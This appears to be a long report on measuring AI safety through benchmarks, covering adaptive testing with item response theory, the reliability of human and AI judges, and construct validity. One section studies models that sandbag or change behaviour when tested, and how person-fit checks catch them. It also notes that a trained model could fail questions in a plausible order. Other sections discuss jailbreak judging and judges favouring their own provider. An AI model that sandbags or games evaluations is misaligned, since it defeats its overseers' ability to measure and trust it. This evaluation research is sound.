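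The formula accounts for question difficulty, so evaluators can compare two models that answered different questions without the distortion in Qwen's average. It doesn't help when a score is missing because of the answer itself, as when an AI judge declines to grade the most harmful answers.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed short test gives every model the same questions. Its designers pick questions that are informative across the range of models they expect to test.

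In an adaptive test, a program picks each question based on the answers so far. It might start by assuming that a new model is average and ask the medium question, which is the most informative at θ = 0. If the model passes, the estimate of θ rises to about 0.5, where the hard question is the most informative of those left. If the model fails that one, the estimate drops to about 0.3. The program stops after a set number of questions or when the estimate is precise enough.

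In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues applied this method to capability tests. In one example, they stopped the test once the margin of error was smaller than the typical gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. That took about 20 questions for a model early in its training and more than 80 midway through. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends adaptive testing from pass-or-fail results to graded scores, and reports that an adaptive test with a flexible stopping rule needs 32% fewer questions than one of fixed length.

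### Eight benchmarks, three factors

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues published *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the largest study of this kind on safety. They tested 192 language models on 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks. They estimated a separate θ for each model on each benchmark, then looked for a few latent factors that could explain how the eight estimates varied together. This last step used the 134 models that had a valid result on every question.

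Three factors explain 77% of the variation in the estimates, compared with 47% for one factor and 69% for two. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Scoring method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
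| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Giving truthful answers | Text similarity | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Phrase matching | Contextual harm |
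| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests that may be harmful in context | Phrase matching | Contextual harm |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.89, so running both adds little information. Truthfulness is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.

Some of the groupings are odd. Do-Not-Answer is a refusal test, but it is grouped with TruthfulQA instead of HarmBench. AdvBench also tests refusals, but it helps define the contextual harm factor. This may be because the factors partly reflect how the answers were scored. The four benchmarks in the refusal group all use language models as judges, and the two in the contextual harm group are the only ones that use phrase matching. Scoring the same answers with a single judge would help settle this. The researchers describe the factor names as summaries of the pattern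 and say they haven't validated them.

The number of factors is also uncertain. Two of the statistical criteria favour three factors and two others favour two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are confident only that there are at least two, which means a single number can't summarise how these models behave.

### When an average cancels out

A model that refuses more requests of every kind will do better on HarmBench and worse on OR-Bench-Hard. The θ estimates for OR-Bench-Hard are strongly negatively correlated with those for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (between -0.67 and -0.77). Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only 30% of harmless ones, while another refuses 60% and answers 65%. Both average 62.5%, although a user would quickly notice the difference.

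Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed OR-Bench-Hard's score before averaging it with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. With the original scores, the ranking from 25 adaptively chosen questions correlated at 0.79 with the ranking from the full average. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard raised the correlation to 0.96. For the average of all eight benchmarks, reversing OR-Bench-Hard improved the results from a random set of 25 questions more than any method of choosing better questions did.

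Reversing the score makes the average easier to estimate, but the average then rises when a model refuses harmless requests, so it measures strictness and shouldn't be called a safety score. Reporting refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately avoids this problem.

### How accurate are the short tests?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-question test for each of the three factors. The 75 questions make up less than 2% of the full set. To check the tests, they repeatedly chose questions using three quarters of the models and tested those questions on the remaining quarter. The errors below are root mean squares, which give large misses extra weight.

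| Test | Error, chosen questions | Error, random questions | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The online summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes these errors as about 5% of a standard deviation, but they appear to be in units of the score, which runs from 0 to 1. That would make them about four to seven percentage points. If they were 5% of a standard deviation, the short tests would rank the models almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.99.

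Choosing the questions carefully clearly helps for refusals and truthfulness, but makes almost no difference for contextual harm. Adaptive tests can be even shorter. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptively chosen questions gave 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones, and ranked the models with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. This advantage fades as tests get longer, and with 50 questions, random selection estimated scores at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

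These savings apply only after calibration, which requires a large table of results to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination. This study used close to a million answers. Even so, 192 models is a small sample compared with human testing, where thousands of people may take the same exam. A question can look highly discriminating by chance, because of which models the researchers happened to test. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated discrimination on half the models and checked it on the other half, the top 25 AdvBench questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Pulling extreme estimates towards more typical values raised that to 68%.

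Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, reached broadly similar conclusions two months earlier. They used existing results from between 29 and 82 models on each of six safety benchmarks. Their target was a correlation of 0.90 with the full ranking. Adaptive testing reached that target on five of the six benchmarks, with at least 80% fewer questions.

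The largest reduction was on AIR-Bench, where six of 5,694 questions were enough. With 38 questions, the correlation rose to 0.94. Meta's Muse Spark has no score on four collections, including AIR-Bench. A short test could probably show roughly where it belongs on AIR-Bench, if the calibration holds for it, and would be better evidence than a prediction from its maths scores.

The other benchmarks gave more mixed results. On HarmBench, random questions ranked models as well as chosen questions did. On SafetyBench, about 556 random questions reached the target, while adaptive testing had not reached it after 3,000. This may be partly because Spagliardi and colleagues had only 19 models to calibrate SafetyBench's 11,435 questions after setting ten aside for testing.

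Spagliardi and colleagues also found that θ can separate models whose scores bunch near the top. On a set of 1,000 hostile prompts from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their θ values ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Such differences can rest on very few answers, since a model that scores 99.9% on 1,000 prompts has failed only one.

### Detecting models that behave differently under test

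A model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, for example by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Item response theory can expose some cases of sandbagging because it predicts which questions a model should pass, as well as how many.

An average model has about a 39% chance of passing the easy and medium questions in the first table and failing the hard one. It has only a 0.7% chance of failing the easy one and passing the other two. Both patterns give a score of two out of three, but the second is about 55 times less likely. A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a whole set of answers is, given the model's estimated θ.

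Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on 196 HarmBench questions. They told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This made the models look safer, whereas sandbagging usually means hiding a capability. Some models received the instruction for every question, some only for their weakest category of harm, and some only for questions containing a trigger phrase. They did about 30 runs of each kind and set the threshold so that the check would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

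| When the model changed its behaviour | Person-fit check detected |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category | 90% of runs |
| Only after a trigger phrase | 97% of runs |
| On every question | 35% of runs |

The check did worst when models were cautious throughout, because their answers looked like those of a genuinely strict model. The researchers then compared θ on a 40-question test with the model's earlier estimate, and this comparison detected 84% of these cases. Together, the two checks detected 94% to 97% of runs of every kind. The comparison with an earlier estimate needs an honest earlier result, which a newly released model won't have. It also can't distinguish a model that is pretending to be strict from one that its developer has retrained.

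A 10% false-positive rate is high if few models change their behaviour selectively. If five of 100 did, the person-fit check would probably catch nearly all of them, but it would also flag nine or ten of the others. Using both checks can only add to the false alarms. A flag is a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to accuse a developer.

The detection rates may also be too optimistic, because the models were following a prompt and had not been trained to deceive evaluators. A model with that training could learn to fail questions in a plausible order. Even prompted models don't always cheat as people do. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied another check from human testing, which looks for people who score worse than they would by guessing because they know the right answers and avoid them. Small language models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead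 of avoiding the right answers.

### Detecting silent changes

Evaluators can save a model's answers, put the same questions to the service later, and count how many results have changed. This shows whether the model on sale still behaves like the one they tested, so it can partly fill the gap that Abraham and Bucknall found.

Some results change even when the same service is asked the same questions again, so the evaluator first has to measure this normal variation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a median of 2.8% of results changed on Do-Not-Answer and 25% on TruthfulQA, whose scoring program is sensitive to small differences in wording. They then asked 16 services another round of 500 questions each and tried to match each service to a model from its answers. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. Two other listings gave such similar answers that they were probably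 the same model under two names.

One service's results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA questions, far more than the roughly 2% the researchers expected from ordinary variation. Its behaviour had changed, but the comparison doesn't show why. The developer may have updated the model, or the company hosting it may have switched to a compressed version or different software.

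### What a short test can miss

A short test is designed to reproduce the long test's result, including its mistakes. If the long test's scoring program counts polite evasions as refusals, the short test will too. A high correlation between the two tests is no evidence that either predicts how a model will behave in use.

Item response theory can find some faulty questions. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for questions that better models were more likely to get "wrong", which suggests an error in the answer key. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% were mislabelled, according to reference labels assigned with GPT-5.4's help. Hofmann and colleagues found that their adaptive tests contained 0.01 mislabelled questions per 100, compared with 0.75 in random selections. But neither method would detect an error that affects every model in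 the same way.

A short test may also leave out questions that matter. Questions that every model passes don't help to rank models, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed them before choosing their tests. Land and Bikel did the same, and safety questions made up a large share of those they removed. But a safety evaluator needs to know when a new model fails a question that every earlier model passed. Even without this filter, a short test can easily miss a narrow fault. If a fault shows up on only ten of about 5,000 questions, a random selection of 75 has about a 14% chance of including at least one of them.

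Calibration can also go out of date. A question's difficulty and discrimination describe how a particular group of models responded to it, and future models may respond differently. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of questions that no earlier model could answer. These questions all get the same maximum difficulty, so the program has no basis for choosing the ones that would best test a stronger model.

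Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, measured how error changes when new models differ from those used for calibration, using a tenth of the questions on seven capability benchmarks. When the new models resembled the calibration models, a method based on item response theory had an error of 2.35 points, compared with 3.54 for the average of a random sample. When they calibrated on the weaker half of the models and tested on the top 30%, the item response method's error rose to 4.28 points, while the random sample's rose only to 3.82. The error of the regression method they recommend rose from 1.93 to 11.36 points.

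Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern. Even on familiar kinds of model, their better item response method needed 50 questions to do as well as a simple average over 100 random ones, so calibration only halved the number of questions needed. Neither study used safety benchmarks, where new models might differ from old ones in other ways. Changing the language can also cause problems. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that arithmetic questions chosen in one language still ranked models well in others, but the results suggest that how well questions on a broader knowledge test separate stronger models from weaker ones depends partly on the language.

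Short tests are therefore most useful for frequent checks on models similar to those already tested, such as successive versions of a model during training. Before a major release, an evaluator should still run the full set. When that is too expensive, adding some randomly selected questions to the chosen ones would help, because the average score on the random questions doesn't depend on the calibration. If that average is far from the estimate based on the chosen questions, the calibration has probably stopped working for that model.

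## How far can human and AI judges be trusted to label outputs?

Most safety tests have no answer key, so a person or a program has to read each output and decide whether it was harmful. The program is usually an AI judge, a language model that labels another model's outputs. If a model's reported rate of harmful answers is 3%, that is the share the judge labelled harmful. The real share may be higher or lower, so even a table with no missing results can consist largely of estimates.

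### How well do experts agree?

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as the severity of potential harm, empathy, and how clearly the answer stated an AI's limits. They first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and practising.

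The three psychiatrists still agreed poorly. The pooled intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in ratings came from real differences between the answers. No factor reached 0.40, the usual minimum for acceptable reliability. Averaging their ratings raises the pooled figure to 0.525, and it would take about nine similar raters to reach 0.75, which counts as excellent.

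Raters disagreed most about answers where mistakes would be most dangerous. Ratings differed from the group's average by about 0.60 points on answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, compared with 0.46 points on answers about ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant, but only about 0.14 points.

The disagreement was also systematic. On the factor for boundaries and disclaimers, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Another gave 170 answers a 4, including 163 that the first had given a 2. According to interviews, this was because the stricter psychiatrist gave a high mark only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while the other was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

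Three raters are too few to show how psychiatrists in general would differ. The low correlation also makes their disagreement look larger than it was in rating points. An intraclass correlation falls when the things being rated are alike, and the four models may well have written answers of similar quality. On the harm scales, 5 is the best score in one part of the paper and the most harmful in another, so it is unclear whether the psychiatrist who was strictest on boundaries was also strictest on harm.

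People agree much more closely on simpler questions. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two annotators read 185 responses to harmful requests and agreed in 183 cases on whether the model had refused. They also agreed on 182 of the 183 responses to which both had given a definite label of safe or unsafe. Readers can usually tell from the text whether a model refused to explain how to make a weapon, but their judgment of whether it spoke well to a suicidal person depends on their view of good care.

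### Noise or a real difference?

In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and found two views of this kind of disagreement. Some saw it as a fault to fix. One developer, who had worked on mental health, described repeated training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to bring experts closer to agreement. Another thought a benchmark had to be reliable to be valid and wanted the field to work harder on reliability.

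Other developers thought disagreement reflected real differences over what counts as harm. One pointed out that people in different parts of the world may recognise different stereotypes. On this view, a benchmark should represent the range of opinion, and training raters until they agree would conceal it.

Consistency helps distinguish error from disagreement. A tired or careless rater makes errors that are hard to predict, while the strict psychiatrist applied the same rule to hundreds of answers. More training might have changed that psychiatrist's ratings, but only by persuading them to adopt someone else's rule. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) makes a similar point about instructions that allow several reasonable readings, such as instructions to judge whether a text threatens someone's physical safety.

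There is still a good case for the noise view. Much of the dispute over boundaries would disappear if the benchmark's designers had raters judge separately whether the answer stated that it came from an AI and whether it suggested professional help. Raters would probably agree on both. The designers would then have to decide openly which one matters, instead of leaving that to each rater. Some disagreements can't be split this way, and for those, publishing the spread of ratings is more informative than publishing an average that none of the experts would defend.

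Many benchmarks instead drop the items on which raters disagree. Li and colleagues, citing Yu and colleagues' review of 210 safety benchmarks, note that 94% disclosed some uncertainty about their labels and that many excluded borderline cases by requiring a minimum level of agreement. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but the benchmark then covers only the uncontroversial part of its subject.

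### Four AI judges, one set of answers

AI judges are cheap enough to label every output, but their labels depend on which judge an evaluator uses. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message from 50 medical conversations. A safe model should notice that something is missing, ask about it, or at least qualify its answer. Four models answered all 50, and four AI judges labelled the same 200 answers. The table shows the percentage that each judge considered appropriate.

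| Model tested | Judged by GPT-5.5 | Judged by Claude Opus 4.8 | Judged by Grok 4.3 | Judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94 | 94 | 90 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86 | 78 | 67 | 64 |
| Grok 4.3 | 84 | 78 | 74 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72 | 72 | 56 | 72 |

Pairs of judges gave the same label 88% of the time on average. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.65. That is fairly good agreement, but GPT-5.5's score ranged from 64% to 86% depending on the judge.

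The AI judges also tended to be more lenient than clinicians. Two independent clinicians labelled a sample of 50 answers without seeing the AI labels, and considered 52% and 70% of them appropriate. The four AI judges considered between 66% and 84% appropriate. All four were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other.

Agreement among the judges didn't guarantee a clinician's approval either. All four approved 31 of the 50 answers, but the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those. An evaluator who saw only the AI labels would have had no reason to doubt those approvals.

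Faulty prompts may explain some of the disagreement. Afrasyab checked the 33 different prompts behind the sample and found that 14 could still be answered after the cut. Seven were rewriting or administrative tasks, for which caution isn't the right test. The judges disagreed most on these kinds of prompts.

### Do judges favour their own provider?

In the table, GPT-5.5 gives itself 86%, while the other three judges give it an average of 70%. Part of this 16-point gap is because GPT-5.5 was lenient with every model. After adjusting for this, Afrasyab estimated that GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers by about 11 points, though with 50 answers this could be due to chance. Across all four judges, the tendency to favour their own provider's model was statistically significant (p = 0.04). This is the lowest p-value the test could give, because there are only 24 ways to pair four judges with four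 models.

The effect was large enough to change the ranking. As the only judge, GPT-5.5 labelled 14% of its own answers overconfident, which put it second. The other three judges put that figure at 30%, close to the worst model's. When Afrasyab used all four judges, GPT-5.5 came third, and removing any one judge did not change the order of the four models.

Larger studies of answer quality have found the same tendency. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers with the models' names hidden. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Every model favoured its own answers, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places. Revealing the names slightly reduced the bias, so the judges are probably responding to a familiar style or a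 shared idea of what makes a good answer.

Ansari and colleagues had not finished their comparison with doctors, so their results can't show which judge was right. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) avoided this problem in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* by using criteria that a program could check. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly mark the criterion as met if they had written the answer themselves. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, this bias moved models' scores by up to 10 points.

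*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, tested a panel of three judges for this bias and found no strong pattern. Judges may have less room to favor a style when deciding whether an answer endangers a child than when picking the best of eight answers.

An evaluator can avoid most of the risk by using a judge from a company whose models aren't being tested. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) did this with Claude. A judge from a second company checked 250 of the labels and agreed with 95.2% of them. Such a judge may not be available for a comparison that includes every major developer. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

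### Judging jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers measure its success by how often a judge labels the resulting output harmful. This year's most thorough check of these judges against human labels is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026). Schwinn and colleagues used five common attacks on four openly available models, collected 6,642 human labels, and compared them with those from four specialised judges.

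On a set split evenly between harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Their accuracy also varied with the model under attack. On answers to plain harmful requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because on some kinds of request nearly all of them gave the same wrong label.

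These figures describe how judges perform on outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful, not on ordinary outputs. To save money, Schwinn and colleagues asked people to label only the flagged outputs. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 (22%) harmful. The first judge had therefore wrongly flagged every harmless output in the set, which contained few easy cases such as plain refusals.

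*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested judges on a broader mix that included refusals. The same HarmBench judge matched human labels on 88.3% of 400 outputs, and the best of six methods, JADES, matched them on 92.3%. JADES breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how far the output answers each one. On a second set, which had no refusals, JADES reached 95.2%. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that labelled every attack in that set a failure would have scored 78%.

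Both results matter for jailbreaks, because some attacks search for exactly the outputs that judges get wrong. One attack, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the outputs. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless outputs, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in K attempts is:

1 - (1 - f)^K

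*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses this formula to show how small errors build up over repeated attempts. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one "success" even if the model never gives a harmful answer. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons, Best-of-N appeared to be the strongest attack but became the weakest once they allowed for false alarms.

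The wording of the judge's prompt also affects its labels. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a prompt, all with the same definition of harm, and gave them all to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the version, while the rate for GPT-4.1 varied by only about two points. The wording mattered most for copyright, where the rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with 4.3 for chemical and biological weapons. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but models in the middle often swapped. Zhang had no human labels, so the study doesn't show which version was best.

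These swings are large compared with the effects that benchmarks are meant to measure. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses across eight models from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger models appeared to become safer under attack, and Maple and colleagues list the judges' behaviour as one possible reason.

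### Why an agreement rate isn't enough

The rate at which an AI judge's labels match people's depends on which outputs the people check. Papers often defend a judge by reporting a match rate of about 93%. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), a judge's labels matched a human annotator's on 93 of 100 randomly chosen responses, but on only 15 of 25 chosen from a difficult group. The judge's stated confidence was high for all of them, so it did not help find the mistakes.

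An agreement rate also doesn't show the direction of the errors. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports 93% agreement between its judge and people on 200 responses, half of which the judge had labelled safe. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge had passed a response that people considered unsafe, so 13% of the responses it labelled safe were unsafe. If that 13% also held in a test where the judge flagged 3% of outputs, the real unsafe rate would be about 16%. Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, the main judge wrongly flagged six responses and missed one.

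A judge may make more mistakes on one model's outputs than on another's, so a comparison can be unfair even when the same judge labels every model's outputs. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an earlier finding that judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of refusing for a harmful answer, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

### Correcting the judge with a human sample

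Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many cheap AI labels with a small number of human ones. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) sums up the approach as accepting that the judge is biased and correcting for it. It is the same kind of correction that Fisch and colleagues applied to predicted test results. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula that amounts to:

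corrected rate = judge's rate on the large set + (human rate - judge's rate) on the sample

Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 outputs and flags 3.0% of them as harmful. In a separate random sample of 500 outputs, labelled by both people and the judge, the results are:

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans: harmful** | 14 | 11 | 25 |
| **Humans: safe** | 2 | 473 | 475 |
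| **Total** | 16 | 484 | 500 |

Humans flag 5.0% of the sample and the judge flags 3.2%, so the judge's rate is 1.8 points too low. The corrected rate is 3.0 + 1.8 = 4.8%.

The standard error combines two sources of uncertainty. The judge's rate on the large set has a variance of 0.03 × 0.97 / 10,000 = 0.0000029. Humans and the judge disagree on 13 of the 500 outputs, with an average difference of 0.018, so the correction has a variance of (13/500 - 0.018²) / 500 = 0.0000513. The square root of the sum is 0.0074, or about 0.7 percentage points.

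| Method | Estimated rate | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 outputs | 3.0% | 0.2 points | 2.7% to 3.3% |
| Humans alone, 500 outputs | 5.0% | 1.0 points | 3.1% to 6.9% |
| Both, with the correction | 4.8% | 0.7 points | 3.4% to 6.2% |

The judge's labels alone give the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong value. The standard error reflects the random selection of outputs but not the judge's labelling mistakes. The corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 875 human labels, so using the judge saved people from labelling about 375 outputs.

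Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample. Having the judge label a million more outputs would only reduce the standard error from 0.74 to 0.72 points, while doubling the human sample to 1,000 would reduce it to about 0.53.

A poor judge can make the corrected estimate less precise than the human sample alone. When harm is rare, this happens roughly when the disagreements in the sample outnumber the outputs that people flag. Here there are 13 disagreements and 25 flagged outputs, so the judge helps. Chen and colleagues describe a refined version that avoids the problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

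corrected rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set - judge's rate on the sample)

With λ = 1, this is the formula above. If the judge's labels are useless, the best λ is 0, which leaves the human estimate unchanged. In the example, the best λ is about 0.8, and the estimate is still 4.8%.

An older method corrects for the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful outputs it catches, here 14 of 25) and specificity (the share of safe outputs it passes, here 473 of 475). It gives a similar rate, 4.6%, but with a standard error slightly over one percentage point, so the evaluator would have done as well without the judge. Chen and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this method in large samples. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits that users set, reports an estimate corrected by the older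 method alongside its main results.

Correcting an AI judge's results with human labels can change the conclusion of a study. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a student tests whether a plain-writing feature improves a chatbot's answers. The judge prefers long answers, and the feature makes them shorter, so the judge finds no benefit. The student then labels 15 random answers from each version and uses those labels to correct the judge's results, which shows that the feature helps. The student needed a sample from both versions because the judge's bias affected them differently. An evaluator comparing eight models would likewise need a human sample for each one. At 500 labels per model, that would be 4,000 labels.

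### When the correction fails

The formula assumes the human labels are correct, so if they are wrong, it moves the estimate towards the wrong answer. If a stricter group had flagged 40 of the 500 outputs instead of 25, the corrected rate would be 7.8% instead of 4.8%. The standard error does not measure differences between labellers. In Afrasyab's study, the two clinicians differed by 18 points on the same 50 answers, so correcting the judges to match one would have given a very different result from correcting them to match the other.

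When harm is rare, careless mistakes also tend to inflate the measured rate, because there are many more safe outputs to mislabel than harmful ones. If the true rate is 4% and people catch every harmful output but wrongly flag 1% of the safe ones, their labels will give a rate of nearly 5%. Having two people label each output and discuss their disagreements should remove many of these errors. Where people disagree about what counts as harmful, an evaluator can calculate a separate corrected rate for each standard.

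The sample also has to be drawn at random from all the outputs that the estimate covers. Most outputs that the judge doesn't flag are safe, but leaving them out biases the estimate. In the example, people who checked only flagged outputs would find the judge's two false alarms but none of the 11 harmful outputs it missed. They would lower the rate from 3.0% to about 2.6%, when it should have gone up to 4.8%. Schwinn and colleagues' correction for false alarms has this limitation because people labelled only flagged outputs, so it can reduce an attack's success rate but never raise it.

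A sample can fail in the same way if it comes from last year's model or from easier prompts, because the judge may make different mistakes on the new outputs. A sample can also fail this way if a developer has removed embarrassing outputs from it.

When harms are very rare, even a properly random sample may contain too few to show how many the judge misses. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. People can label a larger share of the outputs that look suspicious, as long as they also label some of the rest and weight each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. If they check one in 50 of the outputs that look safe, each harmful one they find there counts as 50.

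## Do safety benchmarks measure the property they are named for?

Even when no results are missing and every label is correct, a safety score can mislead if the questions measure something other than the property in the benchmark's name. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, calls such a property a construct, meaning a general attribute that nobody can observe directly. A result such as 430 passes out of 500 is only a count. Treating it as evidence of a construct is a bigger claim, because the claim also covers differently worded questions, other kinds of task and real use.

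A good proxy has to meet four conditions:

- It covers the property, including the cases that matter in use.
- It rises and falls with other measures of the same property.
- It doesn't merely track something else, such as general capability.
- It keeps working once developers try to raise the score.

Spagliardi and colleagues consider it ill-posed to ask whether safety benchmarks agree with each other, because the benchmarks target different harms rather than one shared competence. This objection is fair when comparing a bias test with a weapons test, but two tests of the same behaviour should still rank models similarly, as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench do for refusals.

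### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. If larger models automatically do better on a "safety" test, a developer can report a safer model without having done any safety work.

To find out which tests were open to this, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on the same scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, after reversing some of the safety scores so that higher always meant safer.

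| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, questions with a clear answer | Uses the facts given | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Doesn't fall back on stereotypes | -0.37 |
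| Jailbreaks written by people | Resists the attack | -0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | -0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | -0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. Comparing the safety benchmarks with that figure is slightly unfair to them, because they were correlated with a combined capability score, which is less noisy than a single benchmark and so tends to produce higher correlations.

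The choice of scoring rule can create the problem even when the questions are fine. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while another, the root mean square calibration error, correlated at only 0.20. For a model that is always equally confident, the Brier score is:

(accuracy - confidence)² + accuracy × (1 - accuracy)

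Lower scores are better. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is 99% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident, but scores 0.008 + 0.09 = 0.098. The second model gets the better score because it is more accurate.

Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that gave random scores would have almost no correlation either.

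### What later studies found

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit AI lab Ai2, analyses individual questions instead of total scores. It extends item response theory to estimate several traits at once. Ai2's researchers applied it to results from 100 open models on 16 benchmarks, with more than 34,000 questions. The analysis didn't use information about which benchmarks were supposed to measure safety, but it still found two main traits, which matched general reasoning and safety.

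Most of the tests of jailbreaks and harmful requests correlated only weakly or moderately with reasoning (-0.16 to 0.40). The correlation for BBQ, a bias benchmark, was 0.85, slightly higher than for GPQA, a set of hard science questions. In one BBQ question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, a model that loses track of who did what could answer wrongly without holding any stereotype about age. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that this problem mainly affects the questions with a clear answer.

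Some benchmarks contain both kinds of question. In WildJailbreak, the 2,000 harmful prompts mostly measure safety, but the 250 harmless ones, which test for excessive refusals, are more closely linked to reasoning.

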